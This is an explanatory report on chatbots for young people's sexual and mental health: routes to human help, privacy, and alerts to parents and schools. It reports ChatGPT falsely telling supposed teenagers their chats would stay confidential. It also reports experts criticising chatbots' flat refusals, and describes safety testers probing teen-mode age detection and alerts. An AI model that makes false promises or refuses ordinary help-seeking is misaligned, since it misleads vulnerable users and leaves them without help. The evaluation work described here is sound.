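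The proposal is sensible for people already in care, and it would save clinicians from reading hours of chat. But a summary can still reveal exactly what someone wanted to hide, such as that a girl is having sex and has an angry boyfriend.

The clinician would also see only what the software had flagged. In the SAFE-Teen simulations, chatbots often missed indirect signs of suicide risk, and a summary by a similar model might leave out the same signs. No one could find them if the original messages stayed closed. Tellmi's users had similar doubts about AI. One said that a suicidal person might write "I want to fly away". Another said that someone in a panic might write only that they needed help. The same user also hoped that AI might recognise suicidal feelings before the person having them did.

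The South African service already works much like this. Its staff see structured summaries of conversations and can follow up without learning who the client is. The young women liked its confidentiality, though a researcher observed them while they tried it. Summaries still leave work for staff, and 23% of the 44 health workers who tested the staff side had concerns about their workflow and about coping with extra clients.

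Who receives the warning matters as much as what it contains. Mia's testers wanted it to go to clinicians, but they were adults, so telling parents was unlikely to come up. The teenagers in Bennett and colleagues' study didn't want test kits posted to their homes in case their parents opened the parcel. Some parents in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) wanted alerts about sex, drugs and bullying as well as crises. Outside a crisis, the experts in that study preferred to give the young person resources or a professional to talk to. Surveys of preferences can't settle when a service should override a young person's wishes, because that is partly a legal question.

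One member of the British panel suggested narrower access. If a patient tells a clinician that they have been using a chatbot to cope, the clinician should see the chat. The patient has then at least raised the subject and can explain what they meant.

### Providing care

Tellmi's users were most sceptical about AI as a source of comfort. They valued replies from people who had been through the same thing, and one found it unsettling that a machine might claim to know how she felt. They were glad for AI to find resources but didn't want it to answer posts. Mia's testers similarly wanted a guide through services rather than a friend.

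Other young people like a chatbot that sounds human. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents were modestly more likely than parents to prefer a friend-like chatbot to one that was plain about being a machine. Cliffe and colleagues note that earlier studies also found that people liked human-like chatbots. They suggest their own participants differed because they had already chosen an app built around human contact.

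The Indian results were mixed. In the survey, 48% of respondents worried about a lack of personal connection, but 27% had talked to a chatbot about personal matters, and 79% of those had found it helpful. In the interviews, one participant said that a machine doesn't understand feelings, while another felt reassured when the prototype said it was okay to feel as they did.

People who want human care may want it from someone other than a clinician. The teenagers in Bennett and colleagues' study wished they could talk about sex with parents, teachers, friends or the school nurse. Some couldn't read or write, and some had no phone, so a text chatbot would have been useless to them however well staff supervised it.

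A carer can listen to someone without the chatbot's records, but the records can help because young people often have to repeat their history to each new professional. Mia's testers found this repetition frustrating and sometimes distressing, and hoped a chatbot could pass the information on. Users could decide case by case whether to share a conversation for this purpose, which is unrelated to surveillance.

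### What child-safety experts want

Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, interviewed 19 Americans who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. Each interviewee read two or three invented messages from young people about problems such as abuse or an eating disorder, along with two real chatbot replies to each message.

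Most thought a chatbot should link young people to human support rather than try to be that support. They liked replies that showed some warmth, asked questions before giving advice and named someone to contact. They disliked flat refusals, which could teach a lonely child that asking for help is pointless.

Several professionals said that a chatbot's help, though not ideal, was better than none for a young person with nobody else. One pointed out that it can suggest a breathing exercise immediately, which a person often can't. Another was angry that AI gives advice, but reasoned that young people will ask anyway, so it may as well help them. These professionals' willingness to accept a substitute for human support is more persuasive because providing that support is their job. A minority wanted chatbots only to connect people to human help. One of the 19 thought such conversations should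 happen in a specialised system with links to official services, not in ChatGPT.

The experts also disagreed about individual replies. When a chatbot told a child to talk to their mother, one expert approved and another thought the advice could be very dangerous. They had only a single message to judge from, and a longer conversation might have resolved some of these disagreements.

Young people want to know who will see what they say and what will happen next, but an honest answer may lead some of them to say less. School staff in the United States must report suspected abuse, and one expert thought that a chatbot that told children this would frighten many of them out of speaking to anyone.

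### What people say and what they would do

Most of these studies are small, and their participants are unusual. Tellmi's users had already chosen human support. Of the 19 Mia testers who gave details about themselves, 14 had experienced mental health problems that affected their daily lives, and all had volunteered for research on mental health services. The German study had no boys and excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts, for whom noticing danger matters most. The Indian and German interviews included nobody under 14, and the Tellmi and South African studies included nobody under 16.

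Parental consent probably skews the results further. The German and South African researchers needed a parent's or carer's permission to include anyone under 18. Teenagers who use a chatbot so that their parents won't find out are unlikely to ask them to sign a consent form. The studies may therefore understate how much teenagers care about privacy, particularly from their parents.

Participants also reacted to demonstrations and mock-ups, usually in a single session with a researcher present. Those who said a clinician should be available might feel differently if the clinician took ten minutes to reply, or if the chatbot asked for a phone number first. People may also like a service without acting on its advice. The South African women rated the chatbot's usability as excellent, but their stated intention to seek HIV care didn't change significantly after they used it.

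There is little evidence on whether preferences change with experience. None of these studies followed the same people through months of use. Several relied on interviews from 2021 to 2023, when many participants had barely used a generative chatbot. One Tellmi user based some of her fears on a *Mission: Impossible* film. People who now use chatbots every day might worry less about them, or they might have seen enough mistakes to want more supervision.

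The most useful thing still unknown is how much young people would hold back if they knew staff could read their messages. A service could find out by randomly assigning new users to staff review or no review, telling them truthfully which they had, and comparing what the two groups asked about.

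## How does a young person get from the chatbot to human help?

A young person can choose among three routes from a chatbot to human help: signposting (being told which services to contact), a clinic referral or booked call, and a hand-off to a counsellor or health worker in the same chat.

Young people drop out at similar points on all three routes. The chatbot may never offer human help, or nobody may be on duty when the young person accepts. Those who do get through may have to tell their whole story again. The chatbot's operator often never learns whether the young person reached anyone, which makes it hard to tell what needs fixing.

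### Following a link

Signposting is simple to provide and works at any hour, because the chatbot only needs a list of services and a rule for when to show them. The young person then has to open the link or ring the number, wait for an answer, and explain the problem to someone who has seen none of the chat. Brewster and colleagues found that consumer chatbots often don't name a specific service, which leaves many young people with no link to open or number to ring. Even a correct phone number may be useless at night if the young person's parents can overhear the call.

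*Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot* (Charles, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether teenagers would follow a chatbot's links. The study recruited 224 pupils, aged 16.8 on average, from one Australian school. The pupils tried two scripted chatbots about online harms such as cyberbullying and sexual blackmail, one that used menus and one that let them type. For each chatbot, pupils read two short stories about a character in trouble, played that character in the chat and received links to real support services.

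With each chatbot, 63% of pupils said they had clicked a link. Those who clicked trusted the chatbot more. Their average trust rating for the typing version was 3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.14 among those who didn't click, and the gap was almost the same for the menu version.

The 63% probably overstates what teenagers would do outside the classroom. The researchers asked whether "your character" had clicked in either story, so pupils were reporting a choice made for someone else, with two chances to make it and a member of school staff in the room. Asked about themselves, only 39% of the same pupils said they were likely to seek help outside their family and friends when something worried them, and 42% said they were unlikely to. 26% chose neither chatbot when asked which they would use to find support.

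Even a real click only opens a web page. The teenager may close it, find that the helpline is shut, or give up in the queue, so the number of clicks doesn't measure how many teenagers received help.

The association between trust and clicking is also hard to interpret. Pupils rated the chatbot after deciding whether to click, so a useful link may have raised their trust. Those who clicked may also have already been more willing to seek help, perhaps because a counsellor had helped them before or because they weren't afraid of their parents finding out. If so, a more trustworthy chatbot might do little to get the other pupils to click. A service could test this by randomly assigning users to see different versions of the offer and counting how many in each group contacted the helpline. Charles and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept and warn that results from a simulation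 may not hold in real use.

### Going to a clinic

A clinic referral is harder to follow up, because the young person has to find the clinic, get there during opening hours and perhaps sit in a waiting room with a neighbour. Some chatbots use the phone's location to make the clinic easier to find. SafeHands' *Ask RHU*, a case study from 2019, describes a Ugandan chatbot on Facebook Messenger that answers questions about contraception, HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, then directs users to the nearest youth-friendly clinic run by Reproductive Health Uganda (RHU).

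The chatbot's designers imagined a typical user called Rose, who is 17, lives at a boarding school and has a 25-year-old boyfriend. Knowing where the nearest clinic is would solve only a small part of Rose's problem, because she might also need permission to leave school and a reason to give for going. If she got there, a nurse could ask about her boyfriend's age as well as contraception.

The designers planned a field test with 1,000 young people and wanted to measure how many followed up on their referrals, but the case study predates any results. According to SafeHands, the chatbot has since become available across Uganda and covers more than 750 topics. Availability and topic coverage don't measure how many users went to a clinic.

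A Kenyan project tried to count clinic visits that followed a chatbot's referral. *Lessons from the Frontier* (Djimeu Wouabe, Handigol and Vickers, 2025) describes the chatbot, Nena, which was scripted and covered sexual health and pleasure for people aged 18 to 29. Nena made 1,119 referrals to a local clinic, and the pilot recorded nobody using one. The project's web page, *Sexual and Reproductive Health Chatbot*, says no users redeemed their referrals, but the 2025 report says the pilot couldn't determine whether anyone had.

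The more cautious reading is probably right, since a patient could easily have gone to the clinic without mentioning the chatbot. But if one in twenty had gone and shown the referral, the clinic would have seen about 56 referrals, so either hardly anyone went or the recording didn't work. Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues suggest that a chatbot alone, without other incentives and support, may not be enough to change what people do.

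Some of those referrals may also have gone to people who did not need a clinic. Nena's referrals were based on the topics a user had explored, and pages on sex and pleasure drew the most interest. In focus groups before the launch, Kenyan students said they went to a clinic only when a health risk became extreme. An unused referral is a failure if the user had symptoms of an infection, but not if she was just curious.

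Results from South Africa look better, but they cover few people. Reach Digital Health's *Endline Contribution Analysis* (2024) evaluates B-Wise, the organisation's own WhatsApp chatbot about sexual and mental health for people aged 15 to 24. B-Wise had a clinic finder for about eight months, until a contract between the health department and Wits RHI, a research institute in Johannesburg, ended. Only 1,167 people, or 3% of users, started a search, though nearly all finished it. In a later survey, 71% of the 93 respondents who had used the finder said they had visited a clinic it recommended. Another 14% said the clinic was too far away.

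In focus groups, however, most of the people the chatbot had referred to clinics said they hadn't gone. The survey respondents were more engaged with B-Wise than its average user, and they were reporting their own behaviour to the organisation that ran it. They also seem to have been good at getting care anyway, since only about 10% of those who had needed a clinic for any sexual or mental health concern hadn't visited one. Many of the 71% would therefore probably have gone somewhere without the finder.

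Focus-group members wanted someone they could talk to by phone or online, and several young women described health workers who had judged them. A person who prepares a girl for the visit might help with that, though a better map won't. In Kenya, the Behavioural Insights Team found that community mobilisers, who do outreach for a sexual-health programme called Tiko, played a key role in getting girls past such barriers, answering questions and countering myths.

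### Booking a call or an appointment

When a service books a call or an appointment, the young person has less to organise. A chatbot can also send reminders. Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues describe a test of a Nigerian vaccination chatbot for parents and other carers. The users, about 25 in all, said reminders helped because they tended to forget the dates. They also wanted reminders to ask for time off work and to pack the vaccination card. A teenager who has to miss a lesson for an appointment might find such prompts just as useful.

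B-Wise provides unusually detailed figures on requests for a call. It invited subscribers to its messages to complete a short questionnaire on depression and anxiety. If their answers suggested a risk, it offered them a call from a counsellor at loveLife, a South African youth organisation.

| Step | Users | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribed, so due to receive the invitation | 38,825 | |
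| Started the questionnaire | 11,021 | 28% |
| Finished it | 10,276 | 93% |
| Scored as at risk | 7,370 | 72% |
| Asked for a call | 1,916 | 26% |

By far the biggest loss of users came before the chatbot offered anyone a counsellor, when nearly 28,000 people didn't start the questionnaire. Reach Digital Health suspects that many had simply stopped using B-Wise, as people often do in their first days with a health app, and suggests sending the invitation earlier. But a user in distress shouldn't have to get through a questionnaire to find the counsellor. A permanent "talk to someone" option in the menu would help some of the people who ignore the invitation.

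Among those who received the offer, 26% asked for a call, well above the 10% the project had hoped for. Many of the other 5,454 may not have wanted or needed one, since a short questionnaire can't diagnose depression. But some probably missed the offer. In the later survey, 45% of respondents who felt they had needed a counsellor didn't know that B-Wise could arrange a call.

The call-back's 26% isn't directly comparable with the clinic finder's 3%, because it counts only people who had just scored as at risk. The call-back reached about 5% of subscribers and the clinic finder 8%. These figures therefore don't show that young people prefer a phone call to a clinic, although the focus groups did express that preference.

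After a young person requests a call, the counsellor still has to ring, and the young person has to be somewhere private enough to answer.

### Continuing in the same chat

With a hand-off, the young person doesn't have to ring anyone or go anywhere. It works only if the chatbot offers a person at the right moment, someone is on duty, and they reply before the young person leaves. The young person will have to repeat their story unless whoever takes over can see the earlier messages.

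Getting young people from a chatbot to human help becomes harder as the service grows, as South Africa's Sister Unathi shows. Wits University's *How AI-Powered Omnichannel Chatbots Are Transforming HIV Prevention for South African Youth* describes this chatbot. Wits RHI, the institute involved in the B-Wise clinic finder, built it for girls and women aged 15 to 24. It is presented as a friendly nurse and answers questions about sexual health and PrEP, medicine taken to prevent HIV. Users can reach it on WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger, Instagram and the project's website.

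The first version of the chatbot interpreted messages by matching keywords to fixed rules, and human moderators worked alongside it. Keyword matching could misread a question or miss its urgency, which left more work for the moderators. They fell behind as the number of messages grew, especially at weekends and between 4 p.m. and 8 a.m. These were also among the busiest times, presumably because young women wrote when they were out of school or work.

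The team reviewed more than 50,000 conversations and found delays of over 24 hours, especially where the service hadn't answered a question adequately. A delay that long would matter to a girl asking about emergency contraception. Wits University doesn't report how many delays there were, so they could have been common or rare.

The team then moved to an AI version because human moderation put pressure on staff and cost too much at that scale. The new version answers at any hour, makes more use of context and recognizes some slang and local language. If it can't answer, it asks the user to rephrase the question and suggests related topics. It also offers to pass the question to a human agent, but only during hours when agents are available.

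The AI version should therefore help most with factual questions at night. Human agents may still be unavailable when demand is highest. If they work from eight to four on weekdays, they cover 40 of the week's 168 hours. Adding evening staff might help more than improving the chatbot, and if the AI has taken over the routine questions, the team could move some daytime hours to the evening at no extra cost.

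Distress is harder for Sister Unathi to handle. Phrases such as "I'm scared", "I need counselling" and "I am being abused" can trigger a helpline referral or a hand-off, but the chatbot can't reliably detect panic or distress expressed in other words. The girl in the missed-pill example used none of these phrases when she mentioned her boyfriend's anger, so she might get a good answer about her pill without being offered a person to talk to.

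If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the response depends on the chatbot recognising a trigger word or a moderator stepping in. The chatbot then signposts the user to national helplines by showing an urgent message with their contact details. The user has to leave the chat and start again with a stranger while in crisis. The chatbot can't confirm whether the user contacts a helpline, which Wits University calls a key limitation.

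Nakita Sheobalak, the project manager, says procedures for responding to gender-based violence and mental distress are still limited, and that handling such cases isn't the chatbot's main purpose. The team tries to follow up quickly when someone reports a serious problem, including a bad experience at a clinic. Wits University gives no figures on hand-offs or waiting times since the change, so it's unclear how much faster a user now reaches a person.

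Pode Falar ("you can talk") is a Brazilian service that UNICEF coordinates for people aged 13 to 24. In *Suicídio, adolescência e juventude*, Moreira and Oliveira (2026) explain that its chatbot, Ariel, guides users to a human attendant, who talks to them by text or voice message. Users don't have to say a particular word to reach a person, because the service is designed to connect them with one.

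The attendants are university students who work in shifts after completing a training course. A lecturer or senior professional meets them at least every two weeks to discuss cases and how the students are coping. This is one way to staff a service without hiring a large team of psychologists. Even so, lack of money is the network's main problem and limits both the number of attendants and the opening hours.

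The service has reached more than 70,000 young people since 2021 and handles about 2,000 conversations a week, according to the Brazilian news site SB24Horas. UNICEF Brasil's *Relatório Anual 2025* (2026) reports that more than 21,000 adolescents benefited in 2025. If the weekly figure also applies to 2025 and both sources count the same users, each user averaged about five conversations that year.

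Moreira and Oliveira read every conversation from 119 users whom attendants had recorded as talking about suicidal thoughts or attempts between November 2023 and November 2024. These users contacted the service 1,484 times. The median was two conversations per user, but three users had more than 100 each and together accounted for 28.5% of all the contacts. Moreira and Oliveira see the repeated contact as a sign of how much it matters to have someone listen. It may also mean that some of these young people had no lasting care elsewhere. For them, the chat seems to have become the help itself, and a service needs to allow for this in its staffing.

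The more often users come back, the more it matters that they don't have to start over. Pode Falar doesn't collect names, but its software gives each phone or computer a number and links later conversations to it. An attendant could pick up where a colleague stopped if the software shows the earlier messages. The link wouldn't work for someone who borrows a friend's phone, and if siblings share a device, it could expose one sibling's conversations to another.

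Sister Unathi's design suits a user who wants to know at midnight how PrEP works, while Pode Falar's suits one who wants to be heard. A service that handles both needs could let AI answer factual questions and still show a button for reaching a person on every screen. The button should show when someone will be available, so that a user who sees that nobody will answer until eight can decide whether to wait or ring a helpline.

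### Finding out whether help arrived

Operators tend to report what happens inside a chatbot because it is easy to count. Girl Effect, an international non-profit, runs chatbots for young people in South Africa, India and Kenya. Its aims include directing users to services "when they are ready", according to its *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Vision*. In December 2024 it began a test with 8,000 users of Big Sis, its South African chatbot, who were about to ask a question. The software randomly split them into two equal groups, ICTworks reports.

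Girl Effect's *AI and ML* reports results from a four-week test in South Africa, apparently the same one. Users of the generative version were 13% more likely to access information about health services than users of the older version. Users were randomly assigned to a version, which avoids the main problem with comparing people who click and people who don't. But the result measures reading about a service, which is several steps from visiting one. The size of the effect is also hard to judge without the underlying rates, because a rise from 10% to 11.3% and a rise from 50% to 56.5% are both 13% increases.

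Girl Effect's *Annual Report 2025* makes a stronger claim, crediting its chatbots with a lifetime reach of 2.2 million users and "demonstrated increases in service uptake". The four-week result can't support the claim about uptake, which would require comparing actual visits. Girl Effect had earlier reported that in Tanzania, 48% of people who had discussed sexual and reproductive health had used services, compared with 16% of those who hadn't. But the conversations may not have caused the visits, because someone who needs contraception has more reason both to talk about sex and to visit a clinic.

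The simplest way to learn whether someone got help is to ask them. B-Wise planned to send users an automatic message two weeks after they said the clinic finder was useful, asking whether they had sought care, but it lost these surveys when the finder went offline. Adolescents could also easily ignore or miss texts, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, which observed that young Kenyans swap SIM cards to get cheaper data. A message can also reveal a girl's clinic visit to her mother if her mother sees the phone first, so a service should ask users beforehand whether it may message them and what it may mention.

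A coupon avoids some of these problems. ideas42's *Using Hotlines and Couples to Facilitate Access to Contraceptive Services in Uganda* describes Marie Stopes Uganda's free hotline, whose counsellors give callers an electronic coupon for sexual-health services. The hotline isn't a chatbot and also serves adults, but a chatbot could issue the same kind of coupon. When a patient shows it, the clinic can record a completed referral without telling the chatbot's operator who she is. Clinic staff have to remember to ask for the coupon, and some patients will come without it, so the count of completed referrals would be a minimum. Offering a small discount or a shorter wait to anyone who shows the coupon would make the count more accurate.

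## When should a service alert a parent, a school or the police?

A young person who asks for a counsellor has chosen to tell someone, whereas an alert takes that choice away. Alerts can bring help to a teenager who would never press a "talk to someone" button, but they can also reveal to a mother what her daughter was using a chatbot to hide from her.

An alert usually involves five steps.

1. Detection: an automated checker flags messages that suggest a risk.
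2. Review: a person reads the flagged messages and judges whether the danger looks real.
3. Choice of recipient: some services decide case by case whom to tell, and others settle it when the user sets up the account.
4. Disclosure: the alert can contain anything from "please check on your child" to the whole conversation.
5. Follow-up: someone talks to the young person, and ideally someone else makes sure that this happened.

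### A school chatbot in Putnam County

At about seven one evening in spring 2025, Brittani Phillips, a school counsellor in Putnam County, Florida, got an alert on her phone from Alongside, a chatbot that her pupils use outside school hours. It rated the risk to an eighth-grader as "severe". Phillips spent the evening on the phone with the boy's mother, trying to work out what was happening and how vulnerable he was. She also called the police. According to EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It*, the boy is now well and in ninth grade, and makes a point of greeting her. Phillips believes the episode built trust with his family.

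More than 200 American schools use Alongside, a chatbot that pupils can talk to about their problems. If a chat turns to a high-risk topic, the software alerts counsellors and administrators (Prothero, 2026, *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing*). Phillips, who supports around 360 middle-school pupils, likes that the chatbot deals with break-ups and other "small fires", because this leaves her more time for pupils close to a crisis.

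By February 2026 she had counted 19 severe alerts that school year, from 393 active users. That is roughly three a month, few enough for one counsellor to spend an evening on each. Some pupils set off several, so fewer than 5% of users were involved. The count doesn't show how many alerts were genuine, or how many pupils in danger never set one off. An outside assessment rated Alongside's overall risk as low but found it weak on eating disorders. The company told Prothero it had since improved how it escalates them.

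Some alerts come from pupils, usually boys, who type things like "my uncle touches me" to test whether Phillips will follow up. She takes them aside and watches their body language, because a change in it may mean that the remark was true. Boys who were joking often apologise. If one shows no remorse, she tells his parents what he did. Under the district's other monitoring tools, he would have received in-school suspension. Phillips says fewer boys try this every year, as pupils learn that she really is reading.

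These false disclosures have some value, since Phillips thinks the boys want to know whether anyone cares, and they find out. But pupils with something real to disclose also learn that she is reading what they write, and some may say less.

Body language is also a weak test of whether a child is joking. A boy who truthfully said that his mother hurts him might panic when an adult asks about it and claim he made it up. If the counsellor then rang home about the "joke", she would be telling his mother that he had talked. A disclosure of abuse at home should therefore go to someone trained in safeguarding before anyone contacts the parents, and the law often requires school staff to report it.

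The arrangement also depends on Phillips looking at her phone. She saw this alert at seven in the evening, but she might not see one at two in the morning until she woke up. A school that buys such a service should either have a rota for nights and holidays or tell pupils plainly when nobody will be reading the alerts.

### ChatGPT's alerts to parents

OpenAI began sending alerts to parents in September 2025. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent or teenager first invites the other to link their accounts, and the other has to accept. If software then detects signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The company accepted that some alerts would be false alarms, but argued that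 it was better to alert a parent than to stay silent.

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17, and its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced new alerts about eating disorders. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* now lists three reasons for an alert: a serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating, and the closure of an account over conversations about violence. The alert names the type of concern and suggests how to respond. It contains no transcript, and OpenAI's support staff can't provide one.

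Abuse by a partner isn't on the list. The girl in the missed-pill example could write about her boyfriend's anger without ChatGPT alerting her parents, unless she also seemed likely to harm herself. This protects her privacy, but no adult would learn about the boyfriend from ChatGPT.

A school counsellor who has doubts about a pupil's father can ring the mother or a grandmother instead. OpenAI lets each teenager link to only one parent or guardian. If the chat suggests that this person is the problem, OpenAI's reviewers can withhold the alert, but they have no other relative to send it to.

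The alerts also miss teenagers who avoid being monitored. Linking to a parent's account is voluntary, and a teenager can unlink at any time, although the parent is notified. Critics cited by Bitdefender, a security company, point out that those most at risk may refuse to link. Others may have signed up as adults. OpenAI says its software can estimate a user's age and switch teenagers to the protected version. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes testers who spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts, with references to puberty and middle-school homework. The accounts didn't switch, even when the testers eventually wrote, repeatedly, that they were 13.

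### Do the alerts arrive?

Fowler was writing about tests in the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published on 7 October 2026. Testers posing as teenagers talked openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent. None of the parents received an alert. One tester, playing a 13-year-old, wrote that she had cut herself before and wanted to go deeper, and continued the conversation for 15 minutes. Another wrote that she needed to make a plan to end it and stick with it. Some conversations lasted an hour.

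According to Fowler, the institute's broader testing produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts for one set of 450 prompts. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of those prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline number.

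That figure may make the system look worse than it is. A message can justify showing a hotline number without justifying a text to a parent, and one alert can reasonably cover a series of messages, so the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT missed 249 alerts. The long conversations on new accounts are stronger evidence, because a parent would expect to be told about a stated plan to die.

OpenAI objected mainly to the timing of the tests. It checks a parent's identity before linking accounts, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult, and this can take several hours. A spokesperson said "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before the controls were active, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The company says it is committed to alerting parents within an hour once the accounts are linked.

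Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours. That isn't clearly longer than "several hours", so this doesn't settle the dispute, although Fowler says failures continued well beyond the activation period. A better test would link the accounts, wait two days and then run the same conversations. OpenAI could also publish how many alerts it sends and how long they take.

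The institute gets some of its funding from makers of the products it evaluates. Common Sense Media had also advised OpenAI on the original parental controls and welcomed them in 2025 as a good starting point, so it probably did not set out to discredit them.

The institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, the system will tend to miss a teenager's first disclosure, which for some is the only one. ChatGPT itself was not a reliable backup. When clinicians thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, it named a hotline in 23% of responses, down from 33% before the teen version launched.

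There is little follow-up even when an alert arrives. Tech Times UK reports that neither of the two alerts was repeated as the sensitive conversations continued. A parent who slept through the first message might not have received another, whereas Phillips could keep ringing until someone answered.

### When the user chooses the contact

Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users (18 or over, or 19 in South Korea) have been able to nominate one adult for OpenAI to notify if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. The nominee has a week to accept. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a process similar to the one for teenagers, with two important differences.

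| | Parental alert | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The linked parent or guardian | An adult the user nominated |
| What can trigger it | Self-harm, disordered eating, or account closure over violence | Self-harm |
| Warning to the user first | Not in the published procedure | Yes, with suggestions for starting a conversation with the contact |
| Human review | Yes, though the process for account closures may differ | Yes, always |
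| Target time | Alert within an hour | Review within an hour |
| Transcript | No | No |

The first difference is that an adult can choose the person most likely to help. A 19-year-old student might choose a flatmate who can knock on the door rather than a parent 200 miles away. A 17-year-old can invite a parent to link accounts, but can't choose an aunt instead unless she is a guardian. Parents have responsibilities for a minor that they don't have for an adult child, but a service could still ask parents and teenagers to agree on a second adult to contact when they link their accounts, before a crisis.

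The second difference is the warning, which gives the user a chance to ring the contact first. A friend will probably find it easier to help someone who has called than someone who doesn't know that a company has sent a message. But the warning also gives a person who is determined to die a chance to remove the contact or close the app. OpenAI could count how often each happens to help decide whether teenagers should get a warning too.

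A human review completed within an hour is quick, but still too slow to help someone who has already taken an overdose. The chatbot therefore has to show an emergency number immediately, whatever the reviewers later decide.

### Why most alerts can be false

Crises are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a service has 20,000 conversations in a month, and the young person is in real danger in 100 of them. A detector that catches 95% of these crises and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations would raise 95 correct alerts and 398 false ones.

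It therefore catches 95 crises and misses 5. It also flags 2% of the 19,900 conversations in which nobody is in danger, producing 398 false alarms. Staff receive 493 alerts, of which about 19% are real. At five minutes each, reading the alerts takes about 41 hours, roughly a full week's work for one person.

The service could set a stricter threshold, so that the detector flags only the clearest cases, or a looser one. All the figures here are invented too:

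| Setting | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (catches 99%, wrongly flags 10%) | 99 | 1 | 1,990 | 5% | 174 hours |
| Original (95% and 2%) | 95 | 5 | 398 | 19% | 41 hours |
| Strict (80% and 0.5%) | 80 | 20 | about 100 | 45% | 15 hours |
| Very strict (60% and 0.1%) | 60 | 40 | about 20 | 75% | 7 hours |

The strict setting takes 26 fewer hours of reading than the original but misses 15 more young people in danger. The loose setting finds four more than the original but takes 133 extra hours, or about 33 hours for each additional crisis. Many people would think a life is worth 33 hours, but a school with one counsellor doesn't have that time, and someone who has just read 20 false alarms in a row may skim the next alert.

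Human review greatly increases the share of alerts sent to families that are real. Suppose reviewers at the original setting dismiss nine in ten false alarms and one in twenty real alerts. Parents would then get about 90 real alerts and 40 false ones, so 69% would be real. But reviewers wouldn't see the five crises that the detector never flagged, and they would mistakenly dismiss about five more.

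False alarms make up a larger share of alerts when crises are rarer. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). This figure is only a rough guide because it counts users rather than conversations and includes all ages. If 0.15% of the 20,000 conversations were crises, there would be 30, and only about 7% of the same detector's alerts would be real. A school comparing products should therefore ask how many of last year's alerts were genuine, because "95% accurate" could describe either case.

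The estimate was about 1.2 million people a week. Spending five minutes on each would take 2,500 full-time reviewers. OpenAI has to review far fewer people because most users have no linked parent or Trusted Contact, but a company of that size still has a strong reason to choose a strict threshold. That might explain some of the alerts that the institute's testers never received.

A service can set different alert thresholds for different recipients, because the harm from a false alarm depends on who receives it. A counsellor loses five minutes. A family may lose a night's sleep and search the teenager's phone, and a police visit can end with the teenager in hospital. The service can use a low threshold for flagging conversations to trained staff, require much more certainty before anyone tells a parent, and require still more before anyone calls the police.

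### Confidentiality

The argument for alerts is that an embarrassing phone call, which a teenager can recover from, is worth risking to prevent a death. The chatbot's operator may also be the only one able to alert someone, since most of the young users in McBain and colleagues' survey had told no one. Once alerted, parents can do things that a company can't, such as locking away pills, sitting up all night with their child or driving them to a hospital.

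But alerts may also stop young people from typing the messages that would trigger them. A teenager who says nothing triggers no alert and gets no hotline number or advice. In the invented example, suppose that fear of alerts led 30 of the 100 young people in danger to keep quiet. The detector would catch about 66 of the remaining 70. Those 66 might be much better off, but the 30 who kept quiet would lose whatever help the chatbot could have given. Whether alerts do more good than harm depends on how much an alert helps and how many young people keep quiet for fear of one, and services that send alerts have measured neither well.

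Evidence on how much young people fear their parents finding out is mostly indirect. That fear kept one of Sehgal and colleagues' interviewees away from official services and put the teenagers in Bennett and colleagues' study off having test kits sent home. Neither study can show how many young people would hide suicidal thoughts because a service might alert their parents. A girl might accept her mother hearing about a suicide plan but be horrified if her mother heard about a contraceptive pill. This is a good reason to keep the list of triggers for alerts short and leave ordinary questions about sex and drugs off it.

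Alerting a parent can put a child in danger, because some parents are violent or would throw out a child for being gay or pregnant. Leaving out the transcript helps only a little, because a parent who learns that self-harm came up will ask why. A company's reviewers see what the teenager typed, which may not mention home, while a school counsellor may have known the family for years. When a service has its own trained staff, the first alert should go to them, and they should find out whether home is safe before phoning a parent.

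Services can address the fear of disclosure by explaining the limits of confidentiality in advance. Phillips tells her pupils that their chats are confidential until they can't be. It would help to say when that is, for example "if we think you might seriously hurt yourself, we'll tell an adult, and we'll try to talk to you first". Some pupils would probably say less, as one of the experts in Cha and colleagues' study feared. But hiding the rule works only until the first alert, because pupils will then tell one another.

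ChatGPT seems to have wrongly promised confidentiality in the October tests. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that it told supposed teenagers it wouldn't tell anybody about their conversations, Tech Times UK reports. If a parent then receives an alert, the teenager has good reason to stop trusting the service. OpenAI can fix this before release by writing an accurate answer to "will you tell my parents?" and testing that the chatbot gives it.

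Services can also give young people some say in what happens, as Trusted Contact does for adults. A counsellor might ask a boy whether he would rather tell his mother himself, with the counsellor on the line, or have the counsellor tell her. He can't veto the call if his life is in danger, but he can still influence who hears first and how. This requires someone who can talk to him at the time, so it suits a school or clinic better than a company whose reviewers never speak to him.

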